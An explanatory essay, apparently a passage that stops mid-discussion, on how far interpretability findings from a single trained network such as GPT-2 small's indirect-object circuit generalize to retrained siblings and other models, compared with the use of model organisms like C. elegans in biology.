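# What one trained neural network can show about others trained the same way

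## What does studying one trained network involve, and what could it stand for?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. The work is slow, and researchers usually study a single network, then describe what they found as a fact about "transformers" or "language models" in general. Whether these general claims are justified depends on how much that network has in common with others, including those that the same training procedure would produce if run again.

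### Weights, recipes and seeds

A neural network is a calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts the weights at random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, millions of times. A language model gets most of its training in a long first stage called pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on narrower material, for instance to make it an assistant that follows instructions.

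Most language models today are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, the parts that matter most below, which move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on, or "attend to", each earlier token, and copies over some of what the network has stored there. Each layer also has a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

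The training recipe is everything about a training run that its designers fix: the architecture, the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the hyperparameters (settings such as how large each change may be) and the stopping point. The training seed determines what the recipe leaves to chance. It is a number that starts a random-number generator, which supplies the starting weights and the order of the data. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, and a generator makes those choices too. Siblings are networks that share a recipe but differ in seed.

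*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five small language models, of 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each. It kept the same code, hyperparameters, 300-billion-token text collection and 143,000 training steps, and changed only the seeds for the starting weights and for the make-up of the batches. The batch seed changed a little more than the order of the data. The software shuffles documents before it packs them into training sequences, so different runs of the same model trained on the same text cut up in different places.

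Fixing the seed does not fully determine the network, because the hardware also adds variation. The random numbers can differ. In the tests behind *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), five types of graphics chip given the same seed produced identical random numbers in blocks of up to 40,960, but at 40,961 an older chip produced different ones. The arithmetic can differ too. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a 0.003% discrepancy in the output of one operation from a standard graphics library. No seed controls this behaviour. It can only be switched off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

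Even a tiny difference between training runs can produce a quite different network. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with identical random choices, except that in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one copy classified 41% of images correctly and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%, but with quite different weights. It is therefore best to think of a training recipe as producing a range of possible networks. A released model is one sample from that range, and for most models it is the only sample that anyone outside the developer can examine.

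### Opening GPT-2 small

A mechanism is the set of internal parts and interactions that produces a given behaviour. To find one, researchers first run prompts through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each component outputs. These recordings only identify candidates, since a component can be active during a task without contributing to it. Researchers then intervene by overwriting a component's output, letting the rest of the calculation run, and checking whether the behaviour changes. They call the result a circuit when it is a small set of named components and the connections between them.

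Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for GPT-2 small on a task they named indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, and the network favoured the right name 99.3% of the time across 100,000 of them. They measured performance by the gap between the network's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56.

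Their main tool was path patching. They ran the network on an ordinary sentence, but for one head they substituted the output it gives on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and they passed the substitute only along the route they wanted to test. If the gap between the names shrank a lot, that head had been sending something the answer needed. They began at the network's output and worked backwards:

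- Three heads in the later layers raise the score of the right name directly. These name mover heads attend to a name and copy it. When Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately, each of the three put the right name among its top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in slightly earlier layers steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
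- Further back, duplicate token heads detect the repetition. So do induction heads, which work in partnership with previous token heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it.
- Two negative name mover heads push *against* the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging saves the network from large errors when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the seventh group by accident. To check that they had identified all the name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of by replacing each head's output with its average over reference sentences. The score gap fell by only 5% instead of collapsing, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the job. They left the origin of this effect open, but guessed that dropout caused it, since training with parts switched off at random would favour a network with spares.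 Dropout is part of the training recipe, so their guess applies to every network the recipe could produce, though it came from looking at only one.

The finished circuit has 26 heads. With all the other heads knocked out it keeps 87% of the score gap, which is good. It did worse on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and compared the two. When they searched for the removals that would do the most damage, they found sets of heads for which circuit and network came apart by 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. So something is missing from the account even for this network. (They also left the MLPs alone, and the network cannot do the task without those.)

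The circuit led to a prediction. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then mentioning Mary a second time should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary, the rate at which the network preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that a person could have thought of such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

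### Three widths of claim

All of these findings come from one network. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. There, too, only a few heads directly drive the answer, but some of them do not attend to the two names as the name movers do. It is easy to read a broader claim into these results than they support, so it helps to list the possible claims.

An *instance claim* is about one trained network, for example, that these 26 heads in the released weights of GPT-2 small are mainly responsible for picking the unrepeated name. A *recipe claim* is about the networks that a training recipe produces, for example, that if OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small again with another seed, the new network would also have name movers, S-inhibition heads and the rest of the circuit. A *class claim* is about a wider family of recipes, for example, that transformer language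 models of many sizes, from many developers, solve the task with this circuit.

The recipe claim depends on the recurrence rate, the share of a recipe's networks that have the mechanism. This rate could be nearly 100%, or so low that the released GPT-2 small is a rare exception. The 2022 analysis provides no evidence about the rate. Analyzing the same weights more carefully would strengthen the instance claim but not the other two.

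People lose sight of this partly because the result is so famous. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes indirect object identification as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. Its developers check their software by running six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and measuring how far the heads each one finds overlap with those Wang and colleagues listed. That is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but as replication it amounts to examining the same network six times.

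*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides evidence of this wider sort. It analyses the task in six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which come from three other companies. Each had a small subspace of internal activity (a few directions out of many) where an intervention reversed the answer. If this structure often failed to form, at least one of the six would probably lack it, so the result gives some support to a claim about the whole class. But that claim is limited, because a subspace that controls the answer is much less specific than 26 heads with distinct jobs, and two networks could share such a subspace but have very different heads behind it. The study also has only one network per training recipe, so it cannot separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the recipe. That requires networks that differ only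 in seed, such as the five that He, Wu and colleagues tested on the task in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026).

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training, and that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually do not know whether it also exists in a model trained with a different seed.

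### Cases and populations

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) describes the problem in terms of sampling. A psychologist studying human memory cannot test every human, so she tests a sample and infers something about the population. The inference goes wrong if the sample is unrepresentative, as it was for decades in cognitive science, which relied too heavily on English speakers from rich Western countries. For Trott, the counterpart of an individual person is a model instance, meaning a particular architecture with particular starting weights, trained on a particular dataset. An interpretability study samples one or a few of these. The population is often unclear, because researchers seldom specify which networks their conclusions are meant to cover or why they chose the ones they studied. Trott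 also points out that the available models are not a fair sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes.

Trott borrows two terms from the psychology of personality. *Idiographic* research aims to describe an individual case, while *nomothetic* research uses cases to find what holds in general. He considers the objection that interpretability may be idiographic. A circuit diagram of GPT-2 small would then be a description of GPT-2 small, and there would be no need to worry about whether it generalizes.

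Trott agrees that generalizability is no concern if the aim is idiographic, meaning to understand one particular network. But he thinks the field's aims are arguably nomothetic, meaning to find general laws, because leading researchers have long named universal circuits as a goal and because the field would be far more tractable if circuits carried over from model to model. He also considers a related objection, that automated tools will soon map each new network from scratch and so remove the need to extrapolate. He answers that somebody would still have to make sense of all those maps, which requires an account of what makes two networks alike.

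The reply counts against anyone who writes "language models do X" after studying only one. It has less force against a developer who wants to understand the one model that serves its millions of users and may not care about others trained the same way. Biderman and colleagues allow that explanations of a finished model are useful for things like product assurance, though they consider them limited as science. Both aims are legitimate, but problems start when a study meant to explain one model is cited as evidence about models in general. Even the developer generalizes in this way if the company retrains the model and assumes that the old findings still hold.

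### The hope that circuits are universal

If every network trained on similar material ended up with the same circuits, one specimen would do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that did much to launch the study of circuits, proposed something close to this. The third of its three "speculative claims" reads: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature, for them, is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something meaningful, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that link them. (Wang and colleagues note that their own circuits, with whole attention heads as the parts, are coarser.)

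Olah and colleagues had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image-recognition network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. It concerned low-level features, which are the most likely to recur, and they said they could not tell whether those were typical. They thought a proper test would show that many models have the same features, not merely correlated ones, and then that the weights between those features are also the same. They chose the biologist Theodor Schwann as their precedent. He made three claims about cells in 1839, and one turned out to be badly wrong.

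They also described how the answer would affect research. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could build up a "periodic table" of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer and others would have to be learned afresh for each model. They thought circuits could still be studied if universality failed, but that different studies would be worth doing, much as anatomy would be a different subject if every species had an unrelated body plan.

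### Two meanings of "model organism"

Wang and colleagues ended their paper with their own comparison to biology, hoping that close study of a narrow task in a single network would yield lessons that apply more widely, as the study of model organisms does. A model organism in this sense is an ordinary specimen that many people have studied closely, such as the fruit fly, and GPT-2 small fits that description fairly well.

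In AI safety, "model organism" usually means a network that researchers have trained on purpose to show a fault or a quirk, such as a hidden goal, so that they or others can study it. "Deliberately trained model organism" is a clumsy name, but it distinguishes such a network from one like GPT-2 small, which raises different doubts. The question for GPT-2 small is how far its circuits extend to other networks, a matter of what Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who work on the history and philosophy of biology, call representational scope. A network with an implanted fault raises the further question of whether the fault resembles anything that ordinary training would produce.

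## What makes an organism a model organism, and does a trained network qualify?

For centuries, biologists have studied one species to learn about others. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs because they were simpler than a mammal's but similar in basic structure. But biologists hardly used the term "model organism" before the late 1980s. It spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, when the US National Institutes of Health drew up a list of thirteen species that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the nematode worm *C. elegans* and thale cress, a small weed. The label helped researchers win grants, and by 2010 laboratory manuals were presenting bats, yams and wallabies as "emerging" model organisms.

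In *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), Ankeny and Leonelli argued that this usage had become too loose and proposed a narrower definition. Their short book *Model Organisms* (2020) extended the account to explain how a research community comes to accept a species as a model. The account is a good test for GPT-2 small because it separates a specimen's properties from what researchers assume about it.

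### Scope and target

An experimental organism, in their terms, is any organism that researchers use in experiments, and model organisms are a small subgroup. The representational target is the phenomena researchers use the organism to study. The representational scope is how far they project the results, from the individuals in the laboratory (the specimens, or tokens) to a wider group (the type). For Malpighi's frogs, the target was breathing and the scope extended to mammals. The scope can be much narrower. Biologists who study shell development in red-eared terrapins may learn only about turtles, which may be all they want.

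Ankeny and Leonelli call this projection a classic form of the problem of induction, which asks what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. A biologist needs a further reason to apply findings from terrapins to other turtles, no matter how many terrapins they dissect. That reason usually comes from outside the project, and at first it may be only a working assumption that researchers hope to check later.

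Researchers treat a model organism as having a broad scope and a broad target. They expect results from the fruit fly or the worm to hold for many species, often including humans. They also study the animal's genetics, development, physiology, behaviour and evolution together to understand the whole organism. Dogs are valuable for research on behaviour and disease, but their large genomes and slow breeding make them poor subjects for genetics, so their target is narrow.

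A broad scope alone can yield isolated facts that hold widely, such as how a frog's lungs work, while a broad target alone can yield thorough knowledge of one obscure animal. With both, researchers can combine a geneticist's and a physiologist's findings about the same worm into an account that serves as a reference point for other species. Research on programmed cell death, the process by which an organism disposes of its own cells, is an example. Biologists first identified the genes that control it in *C. elegans*, then found corresponding genes in humans and the same basic features across animals and plants.

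### Standard specimens and shared supplies

Biologists select and breed laboratory organisms such as fruit flies until they have a standard strain, confusingly called the "wild type", which has the features they want and varies as little as possible from one generation to the next. They also standardize the organisms' surroundings. Thale cress researchers grow all their plants in the same conditions so that they reach a uniform height on the same schedule, and may throw out plants with unexpected leaf shapes. Ankeny and Leonelli call the result "placelessness", since the organism should be the same in any laboratory.

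Model organisms still vary. Much fruit fly research uses the strains Canton-S and Oregon-R, alongside others, and researchers compare them to see which findings depend on the strain. Even a standard strain can vary. Several versions of Columbia, the thale cress strain used for the reference genome, descend from one lineage but have probably accumulated different mutations. Ankeny and Leonelli therefore describe a model organism as a family of very similar specimens.

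Research on this scale depends on shared supplies. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory began classifying fruit flies and sending them to other laboratories in the 1920s, and the worm has had a formal strain centre since 1978. Databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect what researchers know about each species. Researchers in these communities are expected to share strains and data, often before they publish. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that "worm people" meet every year, while researchers who study pigeons meet with colleagues from their own discipline.

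On this account, being a model organism is a matter of degree. The mouse, the most famous laboratory animal, fits the account badly in some respects because commercial interests restrict data sharing and stocks are scattered among many institutions.

### Acceptance can come before evidence

Ankeny and Leonelli explain what makes a species a good model in terms of plausibility, which they treat as a research community's judgement. A model is plausible to the degree that researchers consider its use acceptable to their peers and compatible with their existing questions, methods and data. They say that a community can find a model plausible before it has much evidence for it. In the early days of worm research, for example, biologists found the case for *C. elegans* compelling although they knew little about how many of its genes other animals shared.

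Whether an organism becomes a model organism can depend heavily on circumstances, as thale cress shows. Friedrich Laibach began collecting it systematically in the late 1930s, and in the 1960s the editor of a newsletter for its enthusiasts promoted it as the botanical counterpart of the fruit fly. Most botanists were not persuaded. Funding went to crops such as tobacco, and thale cress resisted the chemicals that biologists used to produce mutants in other species. In 1986 researchers found that they could produce mutants easily with a modified bacterium. The US National Science Foundation provided generous funding, other governments followed so as not to fall behind, and by 2000 thale cress was the first plant with a complete genome sequence. Researchers had gained a better way to work on the plant and a reason to work on it together, though it resembled wheat or rice no more closely in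 1990 than in 1960.

### Rival accounts

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), the philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie focus on what justifies extending findings from one organism to another. They contrast the fruit fly with the equations Vito Volterra wrote to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic prospered when the First World War stopped most fishing. Volterra invented a simplified pair of fish populations and chose their features himself, so he could check which of those features real fisheries shared. A fruit fly, by contrast, is a *specimen* of the class it stands for. Biologists extrapolate from it as they would from a sample, even if they have bred it to suit their purposes.

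Membership of a class does not by itself justify generalizing from one member to others, and Levy and Currie describe two kinds of further justification. The first is circumstantial evidence that the class is fairly uniform. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve impulse travels by studying the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They suggested that the mechanism was general because other researchers had already found that sodium and potassium had similar effects on the nerves and muscles of frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. The second is shared ancestry. If related species inherited a trait from a common ancestor, a biologist can infer it in one from the others. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, but Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated it from smaller members of the same family and concluded that the animal probably floats in wait for its prey.

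Ankeny and Leonelli accept that research on model organisms depends on assumptions about shared ancestry, but they do not think ancestry explains why biologists adopted particular species. Most founders of these research programmes chose species without much regard to their place on the evolutionary tree. Genes in the fruit fly and the worm often differ greatly in sequence from the matching genes in mammals.

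Marcel Weber, a philosopher of biology, puts more weight on organisms as tools. As Levy and Currie report, he points out that a lot of work on fruit flies tests no particular hypothesis but produces breeding methods, strains with known mutations and cloned pieces of DNA, which make later experiments possible, sometimes in other species. Levy and Currie add that fly researchers developed a technique for switching on a chosen gene in a chosen tissue, which others adapted for frogs, zebrafish and mice. An organism can be useful in this way even if it represents other species badly. Ankeny and Leonelli reply that the tools have assumptions built into them. Methods from fly genetics, for example, lead researchers to focus on genes rather than the effects of the environment.

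The biologist Jessica Bolker divides animal models by purpose into exemplars and surrogates. Researchers study an exemplar to find patterns shared by the larger group it belongs to. They use a surrogate in place of the species they want to learn about, usually humans, when experiments on that species would be unethical or impractical. With surrogates, they may care more about whether a treatment carries over than about why it works. Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often serve as both, but the distinction is still useful because the two purposes call for different evidence.

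### What a finding means once it leaves the specimen

Ankeny and Leonelli borrow a theory of representation called DEKI, short for denotation, exemplification, key and imputation, from the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. The model denotes a target, meaning it is about the target. It exemplifies certain properties, meaning it has them and makes them noticeable. A key translates those properties into others, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres. Researchers then impute the translated properties to the target.

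Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, defends this approach but thinks Ankeny and Leonelli left the key too vague. Their key covers nearly everything that supports research on an organism, including evolutionary principles, shared skills and funding agencies. Sartori calls this a broad key and also wants a local key, a definite rule that converts a property of the model into a claim about the target. In his example, whether someone has read a treasure map correctly, according to its legend, is a separate question from whether the treasure is there. Background knowledge can help answer the second question only after the first is settled, because until then nobody knows what claim to check.

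The same point applies to circuits. Suppose a researcher finds a name mover head in one layer of GPT-2 small and wants to make a claim about another network. The head's position is of little use, since the other network may have a different number of layers and need not do the same job in the same place. The researcher must decide whether to claim that the other network has a head that attends to names and copies them, a group of heads that do so jointly, or only some internal signal that controls the choice of name. Evidence for such a signal is not evidence that a single head does the copying.

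Sartori disagrees with Levy and Currie about whether model organisms are representations or specimens. The disagreement matters little for trained networks, because reporting a circuit in a single network is not enough to support claims about others on either view. If the network is a specimen, we also need a reason to extrapolate from it, and if it is a representation, we need a justified key, meaning a rule for translating its features into claims about other networks.

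### The trouble with artificial organisms

Bolker's review, also titled *Model Organisms* (2022), finds the book's account coherent but says that it leaves out what scientists most need to know. Ankeny and Leonelli acknowledge that laboratory strains may bear little resemblance to their wild relatives, but in Bolker's view they do not address how this affects what scientists can learn from the strains about living things outside the laboratory. If a model can represent only organisms that vary little, and only processes that the environment hardly affects, it is a poor guide to humans, who vary a great deal and respond to their surroundings.

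Bolker's other complaint is about plausibility. Whether findings carry over depends on how well a model's biology matches that of other species, and a research community can be wrong about the match. Bolker wants to know whether the model is valid, while Ankeny and Leonelli mostly describe how scientists come to believe that it is.

"Silent" is a little too strong, because the book does say that model organisms are likely to be bad models for questions about how the environment influences development. It also reports that the standard worm strain has picked up genetic changes in the laboratory that affect many of its traits, and that biologists have begun to collect wild worms for comparison. But these passages describe limits that others have found and give no way to tell in advance how widely a particular finding will apply, so Bolker's main objection still stands.

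In interpretability, it is easy to see that researchers have accepted a network as a model organism, but harder to see whether it is a valid one. Hundreds of researchers may use the same network because the tools work well on it, and each new user makes it look like a more natural choice. Its popularity is not evidence that other networks resemble it.

### GPT-2 small and Pythia against the criteria

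GPT-2 small is the obvious candidate for interpretability's model organism. Another candidate is the Pythia family, open language models of many sizes from the research group EleutherAI. It includes the five small models that van der Wal and colleagues retrained with new seeds.

Both do very well on **tractability**. They are small enough to run with little compute, and a researcher can read or overwrite any internal activation exactly. Fly geneticists don't have that level of access to a living cell.

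The infrastructure is also in place. Researchers download the weights of both models from the same public website, which works much like a stock centre, and open-source libraries such as TransformerLens give them a common way to record and alter activations. Researchers commonly publish their code, and a newcomer can repeat a well-known GPT-2 small experiment in an afternoon. A recognizable community of people knows that model's circuits by name.

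Comparing a trained network to a model organism is misleading when it comes to standardization, because biologists standardize a strain, which contains many individuals, while every copy of GPT-2 small is identical to the last digit. A fly laboratory that repeats an experiment uses different flies, and if they respond differently, the researchers see it. Two laboratories that both study GPT-2 small are in effect studying the same individual.

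Pythia has an advantage over GPT-2 small because researchers can check a finding about a Pythia model on its retrained siblings. EleutherAI also published Pythia's training text and code. OpenAI released GPT-2 small's weights but not the text it was trained on, so outside researchers can't produce a true sibling, only networks trained by a similar recipe.

The target of research on GPT-2 small is narrower than it first looks. Researchers have studied many of the model's behaviours, but usually one at a time, and a circuit for one task rarely helps explain another. This is closer to how physiologists used frogs than to the joint effort to understand a whole worm. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that each research group will concentrate on part of its organism, as long as the groups build up a common resource. Interpretability has done this to some extent. For example, Wang and colleagues' account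 includes induction heads, a type that researchers already knew. GPT-2 small therefore has the infrastructure of a model organism, but its target has so far mostly been that of an experimental organism.

Researchers attribute a broad scope to GPT-2 small, as they do to a model organism. The evidence for that breadth is thin, as it was in the early days of worm biology. Bolker's distinction between exemplars and surrogates helps to show what is missing. Researchers who treat GPT-2 small as an exemplar of transformers need evidence that its mechanisms are common among them, while those who treat it as a surrogate for a particular commercial model, too large or too private to examine, need evidence about that model. Surveys of other small open networks may provide the first kind of evidence but very little of the second.

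Ankeny and Leonelli might reject the whole comparison, since they questioned whether researchers could study non-living things, even metaphorically, in terms of their development, evolutionary history or genetic make-up. Trained networks fit these terms at least partly. They develop, and Pythia comes with weights saved at many stages of training, so researchers can watch a mechanism form. A training recipe is somewhat like a genome, since networks trained the same way share it and a developer can copy and modify it. The comparison is weakest on evolutionary history, which is the part Levy and Currie rely on most.

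### What takes the place of common ancestry?

Shared ancestry justifies generalizing from one organism to another because organisms pass their traits to their offspring accurately. If a worm and a human both have a gene for cell death, they probably inherited it from a distant common ancestor. Biologists call such traits homologous, and they call traits homoplastic when separate lines evolved them independently.

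Sibling networks share a training recipe, but they don't inherit their mechanisms from a common ancestor. Each starts from its own random weights and forms its circuits during training. If ten siblings all have name mover heads, each developed them independently, so in biological terms the heads are homoplastic, however similar they look.

Networks trained with the same recipe have a common cause, and in one way a strong one, since they have more in common at the start than any two species do. But species can inherit a trait from a common ancestor, whereas a shared recipe provides only the conditions under which the trait might arise. Inferring that two such networks share a mechanism therefore assumes that the same pressures on the same starting materials will produce the same result. This holds if the recipe leaves only one good way to solve the problem. If it leaves several, chance may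 decide which one each network learns, and a circuit found in one network is then weak evidence about the others.

Fine-tuned models, however, do have an ancestor. When a developer turns a pretrained network into a coding assistant and a customer service agent, both start with the parent's weights, including whatever circuits the parent had. Further training may alter or remove some of those circuits, but a researcher who has found a mechanism in the parent has reason to look for it in the children, just as a biologist has reason to look for an ancestor's traits in its descendants. Levy and Currie note that evolution is less likely to change a trait the more basic it is. A reasonable guess is that fine-tuning also leaves the most basic circuits intact, such as those for copying earlier text, and researchers can test this by comparing parent and child.

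So the names of networks may not show how they are related. Two assistants with different names and different makers may descend from the same open network. A new version of a well-known product may come from fresh pretraining, in which case it inherits no mechanism from the old version, even if the developer changed almost nothing in the training recipe. Evidence that justifies a claim about fine-tuned copies of the old version is therefore not enough to justify one about the new version.

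Bacteria pass genes between unrelated lines, which makes it hard to say which ancestor a trait came from, and some microbiologists have argued that this undermines generalizations from *E. coli*. A similar problem may apply to neural networks. Developers often train one network on text that another has generated, so behaviours can spread between networks with no common parent. A network that acquires a behaviour this way may or may not acquire the mechanism behind it.

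Networks trained by different companies with different recipes have no common parent. Their designers borrow from one another, so most are transformers and most have learned from overlapping collections of text, but this connection is too loose to support much by itself. A claim across such networks has to rest on Levy and Currie's other licence, the circumstantial kind. A researcher would look for partial resemblances across the whole class, as Hodgkin and Huxley had for nerves, and then argue that a detailed finding in one member probably holds in the rest. The similar subspaces in six language models are a start on finding such resemblances.

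### Two steps of projection, one of them usually invisible

Ankeny and Leonelli begin their book by observing that biologists take the study of one specimen to provide understanding of all other members of its species. Biologists also often expect to learn about other species by studying one. Ankeny and Leonelli say that this second expectation needs evidence in every case, but they attach no such warning to the first.

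Researchers usually take that first step, from one worm to others of its strain, without argument because biologists bred the strain for uniformity and kept its food, light and temperature constant so that one worm could stand in for another. Genetically identical animals in identical conditions still differ somewhat. Most of the philosophical argument is about the second step, from worms to people.

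Interpretability researchers have to take both steps, the first to reach a recipe claim and the second to reach a class claim. Biologists have done part of the first step in advance by breeding organisms for uniformity. GPT-2 small's designers wanted a network that predicted text well, and had no reason to care whether a second run would reach the same performance by the same means. Whether findings from one network hold for others trained by the same recipe is therefore an open empirical question.

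Generalizing from one network to its siblings can fail when generalizing from one recipe to others works, and vice versa. Every network from one recipe might have a certain circuit because of a peculiarity of that recipe, such as how its text was divided, while no network from another recipe has it. Or the circuit might appear in half of the networks from each of a hundred recipes. In that case, a researcher who examined one network from each of two recipes and found the circuit in only one would probably attribute the difference to the recipes, when it was due to the seeds.

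### Choosing a fruit fly for interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, asks which network should serve as its model organism, as the fruit fly does in biology. A common standard would help because findings accumulate when many people examine the same object. The zebrafish shows that choosing one deliberately can work. Biologists adopted it around 1990, after seeing how the worm and thale cress communities had organized themselves.

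Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued that because biologists pick species partly for convenience, the species they choose tend to lack common features of living things, such as complex life cycles. On Levy and Currie's account, when the specimen is a biased sample, the findings hold for only part of the class. Interpretability researchers also choose for convenience. Small, old and public networks are easy to study, so the field may learn most about the ones that least resemble the large systems people now use. For example, GPT-2 small marks each token's position by adding a learned vector, whereas Pythia and most later families rotate the vectors that the attention heads compare. A finding about how GPT-2 small's heads track position might therefore apply only to an obsolete design.

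Ankeny and Leonelli warn of "organism imperialism", in which established tools and databases make it easier to stay with a familiar species than to ask whether another would suit the question better. Interpretability has a further version of this problem. When developers judge a new circuit-finding method by whether it recovers the known circuit in GPT-2 small, they may favour methods that suit that network, and Weber's tools would then be adapted to one network before anyone had tried them on another.

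Not every study needs a standard network. Ankeny and Leonelli say that experimental organisms are just as important as model organisms, and that an organism chosen for a single question may be the better choice. A researcher studying how attention heads can copy text might do best with a tiny network trained for that purpose. Networks deliberately trained as model organisms are mostly tools of this sort. In Levy and Currie's terms, some are closer to Volterra's equations than to a fruit fly, because researchers built in the feature they wanted to study.

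If the field wants a model organism like the fruit fly, the biological precedent suggests choosing one training recipe and keeping a stock of networks trained that way, with the training text and code available so that anyone can train more. Among the candidates here, the retrained Pythia models come closest to this. They are small, though, and larger networks are more expensive to train, so the networks that researchers can afford to train many times will usually be much smaller than the ones they most want to understand.

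## How well have findings from one animal or one strain held up in biology?

Biologists have checked how far the findings from some of their best-known specimens extend. The checks came decades after the original work because they needed cheap genome sequencing, faster microscopy or a lot of mice. The results vary, and the reasons are useful to anyone generalizing from one network.

### Eight worms with the same genes

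In 1963 Sydney Brenner, who later made the worm *C. elegans* a standard laboratory animal, wrote that molecular biology had solved nearly all its classical problems or soon would, and that its future lay in subjects such as development and the nervous system. The worm suited the study of both. It is about a millimetre long, and an adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons. Ankeny (2001) places the worm project in a descriptive tradition, in which biologists first record what is there and then rely on that record in later experiments. Mapping a circuit in GPT-2 small is much the same kind of descriptive work.

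Brenner's group sliced worms into thin sections, photographed them with an electron microscope and followed the nerve fibres by hand from one photograph to the next. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986, after more than a decade of work. It combined data from a handful of animals, and the data for the adult brain came from a single worm, labelled N2U. Many biologists later treated the diagram as the wiring of the species.

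Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight more worms. All eight had the same genes, ate the same bacteria and grew up on the same kind of plate at the same temperature. Two were young adults and the other six were larvae of various ages. Three people marked the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal) in each brain independently, and the team kept only those that at least two of them had marked. They counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them, then sorted the connections into three kinds:

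| Kind of connection | Share of adult connections | Share of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable: present from birth, with a steady relative strength | about 43% | about 72% |
| Changing with age in the same way in every worm | about 14% | about 12% |
| Variable: absent from some worms, with no consistent trend | about 43% | about 16% |

More than two-fifths of the connections in an adult worm's brain are found in some individuals but not others. These connections are mostly weak, with an average of 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for the stable ones. The worms therefore look more alike if one counts synapses rather than connections.

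The eight worms differed in age, which could have inflated the variation, so Witvliet and colleagues also compared only adults, their own two and N2U. About half of all the connections still varied. This comparison included only three animals, and the team left out gap junctions, the electrical links between neurons, because they could not map them reliably.

Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and those from modulatory neurons, which release chemicals such as dopamine that spread more widely, varied most. Wiring among interneurons, which lie between the senses and the muscles, hardly changed as the worms grew. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that motor output needs precise wiring, whereas neurons that broadcast their signals may need it less.

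White and colleagues could have used the number of synapses in each N2U connection to guess which connections would recur in other animals, but not reliably. When Witvliet and colleagues tried discarding weak connections, every threshold they tried removed some stable connections along with the variable ones. In 2019 another group re-read the N2U images and added 1,109 connections, only 16% of which also appeared in both of the new adults. Witvliet and colleagues suspect that this group used different criteria for what counts as a synapse. Different criteria can produce different maps of the same animal, so an estimate of how much two individuals share depends partly on the criteria used.

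Sibling networks, like these worms, differ despite sharing a blueprint. By analogy, one would guess that the heads with the largest effects in a GPT-2 small circuit are the most likely to recur in a sibling, and that the minor ones are more often accidents of the seed. A researcher can test this guess by training the same model with many different seeds.

### The worm that everyone used

All eight worms belonged to N2, the strain that most worm laboratories use. L. N. Staniland collected its ancestors in Bristol some time before 1956. Ellsworth Dougherty took their descendants to California and kept two stocks, one in a sterile liquid and one on agar plates with bacteria for food. In 1964 he sent worms to Brenner, who named them N2. Brenner's laboratory first froze the strain in about 1970, after at least hundreds of generations of breeding in captivity.

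Worms of the N2 strain feed alone, while most worms from the wild feed in groups. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced this difference to a gene called *npr-1*, which has two versions whose proteins differ by one amino acid. They presented it as natural variation. Twelve other supposedly wild strains, collected between 1971 and 2003, seemed to support this because they also fed alone and had N2's version of the gene.

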